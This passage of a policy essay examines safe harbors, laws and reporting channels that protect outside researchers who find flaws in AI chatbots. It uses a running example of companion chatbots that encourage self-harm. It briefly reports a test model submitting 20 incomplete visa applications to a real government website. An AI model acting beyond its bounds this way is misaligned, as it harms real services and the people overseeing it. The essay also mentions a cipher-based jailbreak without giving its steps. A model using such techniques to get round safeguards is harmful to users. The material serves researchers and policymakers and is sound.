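| | Promise not to sue | Harmful outputs | Suspended accounts |
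|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne text, if adopted | Yes | Covered | No promise to restore |
| Anthropic | Yes, for technical vulnerabilities | Excluded, but reports welcome | No promise to restore |
| OpenAI | Yes, as of 2024 | Academic safety research covered in 2024; jailbreaks outside the public safety bounty | Appeals process in 2024 |
| Google | None in the general bounty rules | Outside the AI bounty, but reports welcome | No guarantee of restoration |
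| Microsoft | Yes, for security research | Doubtful | One review of exclusion from the bounty program |

Strictly speaking, a bounty's scope determines only what the company will pay for. But when a safe harbor protects research done "in accordance with this Policy", as Anthropic's does, work outside the policy probably loses legal protection too. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. The texts above still don't provide it.

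A company that wants its promise to cover more than exploitable security flaws could write: "This policy covers testing for any output or behavior that our usage policy prohibits or that could harm users, whether or not an attacker could exploit it." The policy should also list the products it covers and state that it covers tests done before it took effect if the researcher reports them.

### Who decides whether the researcher acted in good faith

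Most definitions of good faith follow the Justice Department's, which protects people who test "solely" for good-faith purposes. HackerOne's safe harbor for software repeats the word "solely", but its safe harbor for AI omits it. The omission better protects people who also have other motives, such as an academic who wants a publication or a journalist who wants a story.

IBM (2025) requires researchers to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". A company that copied this wording could argue that a critical paper harmed it by driving away customers. If the drafter is worried about damage to servers or data, the clause should name them.

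The larger problem is who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Anthropic promises not to sue people who act in good faith "in our sole determination". It generally presumes good faith when a researcher follows its rules, but it still makes the final decision. Longpre and colleagues consider taking that decision away from the company the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. A company is least likely to judge fairly when it is angry, which is also when a researcher most needs the promise.

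HackerOne likewise advises companies not to decide alone, and says both sides should look to common practice if they disagree. But this advice is in its guidance to customers, not in the statement they adopt. A company could put it in the promise by naming an outside person, such as a retired judge or a university research-ethics officer, to settle disputes.

The promise should also cover researchers who make small mistakes. *Safe Harbor*, a free template for software companies, protects "accidental, good-faith violations" of the policy. Without such a clause, a researcher who sends a few too many prompts could lose all protection.

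### Permitted tests and the handling of data

Rules borrowed from software security can forbid the ordinary methods of behavioral research. Bounty programs usually ban heavy automated traffic because it can slow a service for customers. But a behavioral flaw often shows up only as a rate over many conversations, so a researcher may need to run hundreds of them. A daily limit, with a way to ask for more, would be more useful than a ban on "substantial amounts of traffic", the phrase in Anthropic's policy.

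The clause should also allow researchers to invent personas. The university researcher posed as a lonely young adult, and a rule against false or misleading activity might prohibit that. The policy can still forbid researchers from deceiving the company's staff.

The rules on data need the most rewriting. Anthropic tells security researchers not to "download, or otherwise retain any data that you collect". This makes sense for a list of customers, but a behavioral researcher's transcripts are the evidence, and they may be impossible to reproduce if the company changes the model. Microsoft's rule is a better one to copy. Testers who come across data they have no right to see must stop, tell Microsoft, delete the data and not share it. A policy for AI could adopt that rule for other people's information and expressly allow researchers to keep their own conversations. Sexual images of children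 need a separate instruction, since a company cannot give anyone permission to keep them.

### Reporting and publication

To be protected, a researcher normally has to report the flaw promptly and give the company some time before publishing. Under the template promise from Longpre and colleagues, the researcher waits for a period agreed in advance, usually 90 days from the report.

Some companies go much further and ask researchers to disclose nothing without authorization. Anthropic states that it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them to wait for its written confirmation and sets no deadline for its answer. OpenAI's original bounty rules, described by SiliconANGLE (2023), also required authorization, but OpenAI aimed to give it within 90 days.

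Microsoft requires researchers to keep bounty submissions confidential while it works on them, and specifically forbids sending them to paper reviewers or conferences. A researcher who gives Microsoft a deadline for the fix loses any claim to a bounty. Under such rules, an academic who finds a flaw in an AI system's behavior could wait indefinitely to publish, because the company may never declare the behavior fixed.

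A safe harbor should never require researchers to get the company's consent before publishing. The company can ask for a fixed delay, and for a longer one if the details would help someone cause serious harm. During the delay, it should let researchers tell other developers whose models share the flaw. Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other companies, which is a good clause to copy.

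### Claims by other companies

A company that sells a companion chatbot app may rent its language model from a second company and its computers from a third. HackerOne says a company that adopts its text can authorize research only on systems it owns or controls. The researcher may not know whose model the app uses.

Under HackerOne's text, if another company sues a researcher, the adopter must make known that the work was good-faith research, provided the researcher asks and the adopter has the information. This could help the researcher in court, but the adopter doesn't have to pay for a lawyer.

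GitHub, the software-hosting company, does more to prevent third parties from suing researchers. Before it passes technical details to an affected third party, it tells the researcher and gets the third party to commit to not taking legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission. An AI company could go further by getting its model supplier's consent to testing before it publishes the safe harbor.

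### Restoring accounts

A company that promises not to sue can still close a researcher's account, which is the more likely reprisal. HackerOne's text exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service. This gives a suspended researcher a good argument for reinstatement, but no procedure for obtaining it. Google warns testers that it cannot guarantee to restore an account disabled because of their testing, and recommends opening a separate account for tests.

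The company needs a way to recognize researchers' accounts before its automated systems ban them. Anthropic already has one for security testing. Its bounty rules require participants to register with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne name to each request they send to its systems, so software can separate their traffic from an attacker's.

A company that holds the list of researchers' test accounts knows which conversations are tests, which is a drawback for behavioral research. It could, deliberately or not, treat those accounts more carefully than customers' accounts. A university could hold the list instead and confirm a researcher's name only after the company flags an account. Researchers would then see what customers see, and the company could still check with the university before imposing a permanent ban.

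A clause on account suspensions might read: "We will not close an account because of research covered by this policy. If we suspend one, we will give the reason, and an independent reviewer will decide any appeal within 30 days." The company should also promise to return the researcher's saved conversations and to leave unrelated projects running during the appeal, because losing a month of access can ruin a study even if the researcher wins.

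### Attackers who pose as researchers

The main objection to such a promise is that attackers will call themselves researchers. Someone trying to get instructions for a weapon and someone testing whether a model will provide them may type the same prompt. OpenAI makes this point about cybersecurity, where a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from the code's owner or from an attacker. It also admits that restrictions meant to stop attackers have hindered good-faith work.

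The objection that attackers could pose as researchers is weak against the legal promise, because the company judges the researcher's conduct afterward. Somebody who used the output to hurt people, or never reported it, has no protection, so an attacker gains almost nothing by falsely claiming to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues borrow this argument from an earlier proposal for research on social media.

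The objection is stronger against the promise to keep accounts open. Companies suspend accounts to stop misuse while it is happening, and a review next month is too late if the user already has dangerous instructions. Registration helps because an attacker would have to name an institution and describe the work in advance. It won't stop an attacker who steals a registered account or holds a real university post, but it gives the company a name to pursue.

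Registration also excludes people who don't belong to an institution. One of the proposed tests for keeping an account open is whether the user belongs to a recognized academic or research organization. Southen, an independent artist, might well have failed it. Any registration scheme therefore needs another way for journalists, artists and ordinary users to qualify, perhaps by having a university or nonprofit vouch for them.

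Vetted access is stricter still, since the company checks people before giving them tools or models that it withholds from everyone else. OpenAI has a pilot of this kind for cybersecurity defenders, and Johnson describes its network of approved testers, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year on assignments OpenAI commissions. Vetting is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, but if it were the only route, the company would control who examines its products.

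How strictly a company checks researchers should depend on how dangerous their tests are. Tests for weapons instructions can require vetting. Tests for flattery, bias or encouragement of self-harm can rely on registration and later review, because a transcript of a chatbot being cruel to an imaginary person is of little use to an attacker. In both cases, the company can keep its usual safety filters running, since a safe harbor stops it from punishing the researcher but doesn't oblige it to answer every prompt. Longpre and colleagues concede that the trade-off between wider testing and misuse needs more empirical study. A company running such a scheme could contribute evidence by publishing how many registered accounts it caught in real misuse.

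### What the promise cannot do

A company can give up its own claims, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Its permission still helps a researcher fight a hacking charge, but not a charge over illegal images. One company's promise also doesn't bind another, so the university researcher needs to read three policies, which may all differ.

The company can also change its terms. Microsoft may change its bounty terms or cancel the program at any time. Anthropic may change its policy too, but vulnerabilities already disclosed stay under the version in force when they were reported. This is useful, but it leaves someone who has finished testing and not yet reported exposed to the new terms. A better clause would apply the rules in force on the day of the test. HackerOne advises companies never to withdraw protection retroactively, though this too is in the guidance and not in the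 text companies adopt.

Researchers may find it difficult to enforce a promise that a company has broken. HackerOne describes a safe harbor as a binding commitment, and an American court might well hold a company to a promise that a researcher had reasonably relied on. A researcher who read the policy only after testing would have a weaker case. Microsoft's terms also limit a participant's recovery from the company to $100 in direct damages, less than most lawyers charge for an hour. In practice, the promise is more useful as a defense if the company sues than as grounds for suing the company.

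The university researcher could ask each company in writing whether its policy covers the tests. A clear yes would protect the researcher better than an ambiguous web page. But asking also reveals to the company that somebody has been testing its chatbot, so the researcher should save the transcripts before asking and not identify the account.

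## Protecting finders by statute

A legislature can protect finders in ways that no company can. It can stop prosecutors from bringing charges, bind every AI company at once, order companies to give researchers access, and make a contract term unenforceable whether or not the company agrees. Statutory protection is also harder to withdraw, since repeal takes a vote, whereas Microsoft can cancel its bounty program at any time.

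The US has no such law for people who test AI. The Justice Department's policy on charging security researchers expressly gives them no right they could enforce in court. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) points out that Congress encourages bug bounties and legal protection for security research, but not yet for AI safety research.

### What state AI laws do for researchers

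Disclose.io, a group that promotes safe harbors for security researchers, reviewed ten state bills on *frontier models*, the most capable AI models, in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). The bills came from seven states, and as of August 24, 2026, four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They mostly regulate large developers, for example by requiring them to publish a safety framework (a plan for preventing catastrophes) and report serious incidents. None penalizes researchers, and none has a safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses a frontier model. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would override many state AI laws and has no such safe harbor either.

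The state bills that pass tend to be modest and mirror what the industry already does, the Washington think tank CSIS observes in *Toward a Federal Framework*. A safe harbor would go further, because companies rarely offer broad protection to outside testers.

Disclose.io worries that these laws could still harm research indirectly. Most require a developer to plan for the risk that its model will carry out or assist a cyberattack that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. No authorized security test comes near that threshold. But a developer can't tell from one prompt how much damage will follow, so it restricts the model's ability to hack at all. A security tester's request may look just like an attacker's, and the developer now has a legal reason to refuse both.

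This is an inference, as Disclose.io says. No bill requires a developer to refuse legitimate testers, and companies were already refusing hacking requests before the legislatures acted, so it would be hard to show that a law caused any particular refusal. The argument is also about people who use an AI model to test other software. Among people who test the model itself, it applies best to those probing for hacking or weapons knowledge. It matters little for the university researcher, because a chatbot that encourages self-harm would not qualify as a catastrophe under these laws.

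Disclose.io proposes adding a sentence to each bill stating that nothing in it requires a developer to restrict, refuse or monitor good-faith research on systems the user has permission to test. The developer's lawyers could then cite that sentence when an auditor asks why the model helps with such research. According to the review, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, goes further and recommends that developers adopt a safe harbor for outside safety researchers. But the guidance is voluntary and was still a draft in August 2026.

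### Why Connecticut's definition is weaker than a safe harbor

The review presents Connecticut as a model for other states because its definition of a cyberattack depends on permission. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an attacker must get into computers or stored data "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" and must "impair the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information". A tester with a signed contract has authorization, so the test isn't a cyberattack even if it looks like one.

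Connecticut's definition determines only whether a test counts as a cyberattack. It doesn't limit what the developer may do to the tester, as a safe harbor would. A developer can agree that no cyberattack took place and still block the prompts, close the account or sue for breach of contract. The definition helps most where the owner has already given permission, which independent researchers often lack.

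Even this modest benefit may not exist in Connecticut. The definition applies to only one section of the Act, which protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Disclose.io lists Connecticut among the states that require a safety framework, but that section contains no such duty. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend also concludes in *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* that the state requires no safety plans. If developers have no duty to plan for cyberattacks, defining the term more narrowly can't make them more lenient toward testers.

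The university researcher may get more help from another part of the Act. From January 1, 2027, anyone who operates an AI companion in Connecticut must have and publish a protocol for detecting users at risk of suicide or self-harm, and must take measures to prevent output that encourages either. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, so a researcher who repeats the tests after that date could send that office the transcripts, although the Act doesn't protect the researcher for doing so.

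Connecticut's *Raised Bill No. 403* (2026) would also have given immunity to people who look for vulnerabilities in the state's own computer systems, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The last action the tracker lists is a hearing in March 2026. A state can more easily forgive people for testing its own systems than for testing a private company's, but people who find AI flaws need protection when they test private companies' systems.

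### Immunity in Portugal and Belgium

Portugal and Belgium protect people who test systems without the owner's permission. Portugal amended its cybercrime law in December 2025. The new Article 8-A covers acts such as unauthorized access and the interception of data, according to ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* lists the main conditions:

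- The researcher must not act for economic advantage.
- The methods must be proportionate. Denial-of-service attacks, phishing, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and stealing or altering data are all forbidden.
- The work must not disrupt the service, harm anyone or violate protected personal data.
- The researcher must report the finding and otherwise keep it confidential.
- The researcher must delete the data within ten days of the fix.

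Accounts differ on who should receive the report. Infosecurity Magazine names the system's owner and the data protection regulator, while HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* names the owner, the data holder and the national cybersecurity authority. A finder should check the Portuguese text before sending a report.

Belgium's law of April 2024 sets out a more detailed procedure. It protects individuals and organizations, and Mondaq's *Protecting ethical hackers under Belgian law* explains that the owner of the system need not be subject to the European security rules that the law implements. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the agency that receives the reports, gives these conditions:

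- The researcher must act without intent to defraud or harm, and cannot ask for money that the owner had not already agreed to pay.
- The testing must go no further than necessary to show that the vulnerability exists.
- Within 24 hours of discovery, the researcher must send a short notice to both the owner and the agency. A full report is due within 72 hours of discovery.
- The researcher must not publish details without the agency's consent. If the agency makes no decision within 90 days of a formal request, the researcher may assume that it has no objection.
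- Testing the police, the military, major nuclear sites and certain other bodies requires a written agreement in advance.

The protection covers specified offenses, including unauthorized access and breach of professional secrecy. People who learn of a vulnerability through their job can report it to the agency without breaching their duty of secrecy. This could help an invited evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The agency checks whether researchers followed the rules, but the courts make the final decision.

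Neither law clearly covers a behavioral flaw. Belgium defines a vulnerability as a weakness that "can be exploited by a cyber threat", which doesn't describe a chatbot that gradually agrees with a lonely user that life is hopeless. Portugal's law covers people who find vulnerabilities or otherwise improve cybersecurity, and someone who reports that chatbot doesn't clearly do either. Both laws are much more likely to cover a jailbreak that exposes another customer's data.

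The conditions also suit software better than chatbots. The university researcher has been collecting transcripts for a month and would have trouble meeting Belgium's 24-hour deadline. The deadline allows a reasonable period for checking first, and a flaw that appears only as a rate over many conversations takes longer to check, but a month would be hard to justify. Portugal's deletion rule could force the researcher to delete the transcripts that show what the model did before the fix. Although "social engineering" normally means deceiving people, a hostile lawyer might apply the term to a researcher who poses as someone else to a chatbot.

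Belgium also protects only research on products, systems and networks located there, and chatbot users seldom know which country's data center is processing their prompts. The agency warns that researchers may still face charges abroad.

Other European countries give researchers less protection, or protect them differently. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*, published by Disclose.io, lists Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal as the EU members with protective legislation. But a Belgian official interviewed in The Daily Swig's *New legal protections for security researchers* described the Dutch protection as an indication from prosecutors that they would not bring charges. He called Belgium's policy the most comprehensive, though he worked for the agency that runs it.

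British ministers have said they want a defense for security researchers. An amendment before the House of Lords would have required only a government report on whether such a defense was needed. Two committee sittings in September 2026 ended without reaching the amendment, according to Disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to information instead of immunity. It applies to very large online platforms and search engines, which are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. A researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. If the regulator approves, the company must hand over data it would normally keep private. The company can ask for changes if the request would expose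 trade secrets or create a serious security problem, but the regulator decides.

To become a *vetted researcher*, a person must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show they can keep the data secure, and promise to publish the results free of charge. A separate rule gives a wider group, including researchers at nonprofits, access to data already public on the service.

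The subject matter fits behavioral flaws much better than that of the Portuguese and Belgian laws. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Encouragement of self-harm clearly counts as such a risk. A researcher could, for example, ask how often a company's own systems had flagged conversations that encouraged self-harm, which nobody can learn from one account.

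The Act may not cover the chatbot at all. It defines an online platform as a service that stores users' content and spreads it to the public, and a private conversation with a companion app does neither. A chatbot is more likely to be covered if it is built into a designated social network or also works as a search engine. A small companion app would fall below the user threshold anyway.

Article 40 also doesn't permit researchers to test a model with hostile prompts, but where it applies, it can override terms of service. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including terms that prohibited eligible researchers from collecting the site's public data. The Act bound X even though the company had not promised to allow this research.

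### Who counts as an AI whistleblower

Whistleblower laws protect people who report danger, so a finder might hope to qualify. Most of them, however, protect employees.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to punish a *covered employee* for reporting what the employee reasonably believes is a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

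SB 53 requires the state to let members of the public report critical safety incidents. The university researcher could in principle use this channel, but the flaw probably falls outside the Act's definition of an incident, and the Act protects only employees from retaliation.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, would set a lower bar by covering reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that this suits AI because many of its most serious risks are not yet illegal. A chatbot that encourages self-harm could plausibly count as such a danger. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections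 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment covers contractors as well as employees.

European law is broader. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects anyone who learns of a breach through their work, including contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers and job applicants. The EU's AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act itself. The European AI Office, which supervises the largest models, has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. But the flaw still has to breach EU law, and some troubling chatbot behavior may not.

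| | Contractor | Invited evaluator | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No |
| Proposed federal protection, in the defense bill version | Yes | Only if they count as a contractor | No |
| EU directive | Yes | Probably, if they learned of the breach through the contract | Doubtful |

The EU entry for independent researchers is "doubtful" because an academic who tests chatbots for a living finds flaws through work. The directive also lists cancelling a contract for services as retaliation, which could describe closing a paid account. But the directive was written mainly to protect people who depend economically on the organization they report, and a customer with a monthly subscription hardly does. A finder would be wise to consult a lawyer before relying on this argument.

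Adding researchers to an employment law wouldn't solve the problem either. The usual remedies are reinstatement and back pay, which don't help the university researcher, who never worked for the companies. A company can also deny an invited evaluator the next contract without firing anyone. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave also complain about confidentiality agreements that prevent researchers from publishing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release, so he knows these agreements firsthand. A law for outsiders would have to forbid what companies can do to them, such as suspending their accounts, withdrawing access and enforcing confidentiality agreements.

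### Leniency for companies that report incidents

In October 2026, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. This followed Anthropic's admission that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

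A month later, the task force softened its approach. It advised federal agencies to limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software company, and its account relies on an unnamed official, so the details are uncertain. Advice to agencies doesn't change the law or stop private lawsuits.

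The reported advice offers finders no direct benefit. If an outsider discovers an incident and the company reports it to the government, the company may receive leniency while the outsider can still be banned. Finders might benefit indirectly if companies become less afraid of the consequences of a report. An agency could do more by refusing leniency to any company that retaliates against the finder.

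### Choices in drafting a finder's statute

**Immunity or defense.** Immunity is meant to stop a case at the start, whereas a defense helps only once the case has begun. Going through a trial may harm a lone academic more than losing it would. The objection to immunity is that attackers will claim it too. A drafter could include a presumption of good faith for finders who kept records and reported the flaw. The company or prosecutor would then have to produce evidence of bad faith at the start of the case. Someone who stole data or demanded money would lose the presumption quickly.

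**Criminal or civil protection.** Portugal's exemption covers criminal punishment, but the university researcher is much more likely to face a ban or a contract claim. A useful statute would therefore also limit the company's contract. It might read: "A contract term is void to the extent that it prohibits a user from testing an AI system in good faith for a flaw, or from reporting one." It should also let a court restore an account closed in retaliation, and its penalties should be large enough to matter. Connecticut's maximum penalty for mistreating an AI whistleblower is $1,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue.

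**Conditions.** The most important condition is what the finder may look for. A law limited to "vulnerabilities" will probably exclude behavioral flaws, so the statute should cover harmful outputs whether or not an attacker could exploit them. A short reporting deadline makes sense for a software bug that criminals could soon use, but a behavioral researcher needs time to measure how often a flaw occurs. The deadline could instead run from the end of a planned series of tests, with an earlier deadline if somebody is in immediate danger. Researchers should be able to keep their own transcripts, use invented personas and receive a salary or research grant. A ban on demanding money from the company is enough to address extortion.

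The company should not certify a researcher's good faith, since it is a party to the dispute. A regulator can approve researchers in advance, as under Article 40, which gives them certainty but takes time and excludes people without an institution. A court can decide afterward, as in Belgium, which excludes nobody but leaves researchers unsure on the day of the test whether they are protected. A statute can offer both options by letting researchers who want certainty register with a university or regulator, while anyone else could still rely on the law in court. Registration should never be required, because people may find flaws through ordinary use, as the users who found the eating-disorder chatbot's bad advice did, and they have no reason to register beforehand.

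## Receiving and answering flaw reports

Legal protection lets a finder send a report without much fear, but somebody at the company still has to read it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for reporting policies at 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned flaws specific to AI. Among companies that supply the underlying models, just 8% lacked a channel. The university researcher can therefore expect to find a reporting address at a large developer, but perhaps not at a small companion app.

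### From the first message to a closed case

Receiving reports starts with a page that finders can locate, ideally with a single address for all kinds of flaws. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers struggled to work out which to use. When finders can't locate the right address, they go from a bug bounty page that excludes the flaw to a help form meant for customers.

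*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a way around models' safeguards and the research team's attempts to report it to Anthropic and OpenAI. The team says it wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again in May, but received no meaningful feedback and found no other channel for reporting jailbreaks. The researchers then emailed individual Anthropic staff, one of whom promised to pass the report on. They also used OpenAI's content form and received useful replies within days.

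By contrast, OpenAI left unanswered nearly all the reports CCDH sent while posing as a 13-year-old. Staff may recognize a serious report more easily when it comes from academics. Two small cases aren't enough to show this, but a company could check by comparing its reply rates for researchers and ordinary users.

The company should acknowledge each report with a case number and a date by which the finder will hear more. Without an acknowledgment, the finder can't tell whether the report is in a spam folder, waiting in a queue or being reviewed by an engineer. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mention AI included a commitment about response times, compared with 31% of the others. Some companies promised a reply within 90 days and others only "as soon as possible".

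*Triage* means sorting reports by validity, severity and the team that should act. A report of a behavioral flaw needs to reach the people responsible for how the model behaves. Security staff who receive it by mistake may quickly reject it because there is no attacker, without addressing the harm. Many written policies encourage this. Piao and colleagues counted ten mentions of harmful or insecure output as within a policy's scope and twelve as outside it. For jailbreaks, they counted three within scope and eight outside it.

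Companies usually explained such exclusions by saying that the flaw had no demonstrable impact or was expected behavior. One of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks was that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This makes sense for security, since no other customer is affected, but a chatbot that encourages self-harm can hurt the user in their own session. Triage staff also have to sort through many worthless reports, especially where the company pays for valid ones.

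Next, the company tries to reproduce the flaw. For a behavioral flaw, staff need to know how often it occurred and over how many conversations. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the model's version, the finder's location and how the finder accessed the model, such as through the website or another company's product. Most reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

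If a report lacks these details, the company's staff may be unable to reproduce the flaw. They might, for example, try two short chats when the flaw appears only around the fortieth message. When the company reports this result to the finder, it should state which model it tested, how many conversations it ran and how long they were, so the finder can judge whether the test was fair.

The company then fixes the flaw or explains why it won't. Fix times for software offer a benchmark. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software companies, gives them 120 days to produce a fix. *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models find software vulnerabilities, sampled 1,417 of the initiative's notices. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome browser team took a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026 to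 fix flaws that outsiders reported. Both figures cover only flaws that companies fixed. When finders sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, the maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the reported flaws.

A developer that retrains a model or adds a filter should report how often the behavior occurred before and after, because few fixes will bring the rate to zero. A developer may also have a good reason to leave a flaw alone, since the only available filter might stop the chatbot from talking about suicide with people who need help. A finder who is told the reason can challenge it or publish it beside the finding. The worst response is to change the model without telling the finder.

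If other developers' models may share the flaw, the company should warn them or help the finder do so. *Whisper Leak* (2025) reported a flaw to 28 AI providers in June 2025 that could let an eavesdropper learn something about encrypted chats from traffic patterns. OpenAI and xAI dealt with it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some providers declined and gave reasons, and several never answered despite repeated reminders. Companies have long practice in handling security flaws like this one, so a report about harmful conversations may well get a worse response.

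Before closing the case, the company should invite the finder to test the fix. Finally, it closes the case and tells the finder what it changed and when. If the company doesn't share this, the finder may learn the outcome only by running the tests again.

### A shared form for AI flaws

FLARE-AI is meant to make flaw reports easier to send and more useful to receive. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. OpenAI runs two of them, and Anthropic and Google run one each. The others include those run by CERT/CC and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, several public databases of AI incidents, and 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, has a reporting framework but no public form.

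Only three of the 12 reporting systems allow anonymous reports. Nine offer a way to make the flaw public, and eight share reports or coordinate with other organizations. The number of fields on the form ranges from seven for OpenAI, which uses Bugcrowd, to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said they need to know this because it affects how urgently they must act.

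Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including nine people at AI developers and 14 academics. Finders wanted a form with few questions, because long forms put people off, while recipients wanted enough detail to act without writing back for more. Security researchers also tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found.

The comments led to several changes. For example, the designers renamed the "policy violations" field "potential policy violations", because the original seemed to require reporters to admit wrongdoing. They also added separate ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society. The two can differ for a flaw like flattery, which may do little damage in one conversation but a great deal across millions.

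The form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

A yes to the question about abuse material stops the report and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact. The answers about harm and bad intent sort all other reports into four types:

| | Someone with bad intent could use it | No bad intent involved |
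|---|---|---|
| **Harm has occurred** | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability | Hazard |

Six fields are required: the reporter's identifier, the AI system, the kind of flaw, a description, the impact and the time. Contact details are optional. The type of report determines which further questions appear. Finders can fill in up to 30 fields, including steps for reproducing the flaw, statistics, evidence and plans for publication.

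The finder can download the finished report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server, or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once. The software suggests recipients based on the AI system and the type of flaw. It also produces a machine-readable version that recipients can load into their own case systems.

Nobody yet knows whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or more repairs. The trial sessions showed where people got stuck on the form, but Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. Several organizations have committed to connecting their systems to it, which should help deliver reports, but a developer can still ignore a well-organized one. Easier reporting could also add to the backlog, and some of the security researchers warned that near-identical reports might flood the system.

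### Reporting the companion-chatbot flaw to three companies

Suppose the university researcher ran 40 conversations of 60 messages with each chatbot. On the FLARE-AI form, the researcher answers no to the question about harm, because the only user was fictional, and no to the question about bad intent, because the flaw needs no attacker. The report therefore counts as a hazard.

The "hazard" label is accurate, but most developer forms exclude hazards, so a security team that receives the report may not forward it. The researcher should ask in the opening line for the report to go to the staff responsible for self-harm and model behavior.

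The description could then read: "In 40 conversations of 60 messages each, the chatbot agreed that the user was a burden in 22 and encouraged self-harm in 9. Neither behavior appeared in the first 12 messages. Your usage policy prohibits encouraging self-harm." Below that, the researcher would list the dates, the model name shown in the app, the account type, the country and the invented persona, and attach all 40 transcripts. If the researcher sent only the nine worst, the recipient could object that they were unusual.

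FLARE-AI can send one report to all three companies, but each needs its own figures and transcripts. The researcher can write the report once and adapt it for each company, adding that two other developers' models behaved similarly.

The optional session identifier lets the company find the original conversation in its own logs, which is better evidence than a transcript that somebody could have edited. It also identifies the account, which the company might then close. A researcher with no promise of protection could send the transcripts first and the identifiers after the company agrees in writing to leave the account open. This gives limited protection, because the company could still find the account by searching its logs for the wording of the transcripts. Anonymous reporting has the same weakness and also makes it harder for the company to ask questions.

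The researcher should not send the report to the public databases until ready to publish. It helps to keep a dated log of every message and reply. If a company hasn't acknowledged the report after two weeks, the researcher could send it again through another channel, and look for outside help after a month. These intervals are suggestions, since there is no accepted standard for behavioral flaws.

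### How journals respond to sleuths

Scientific journals have received reports from outsiders for much longer than AI companies have, and their record shows how little a reporting channel may achieve. Journals have many flawed papers to deal with. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, examined the images in 20,621 papers from 40 journals. They found problems in 3.8%, or nearly 800 papers, and at least half of those showed signs of deliberate manipulation.

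A Dutch team later tracked what journals did about such problems. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) began as a planned review of treatments for brain injury after a type of stroke. The team abandoned the review because 243 of the 608 papers were problematic, nearly all due to their images. Starting in August 2023, they posted their findings on PubPeer under a real name and wrote to the journals or publishers.

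By the end of July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of the 243 papers and retracted 19. Seven more carried an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, and five had a notice that the publisher was investigating. About two-thirds had no notice. That share should fall because some of the reports were recent.

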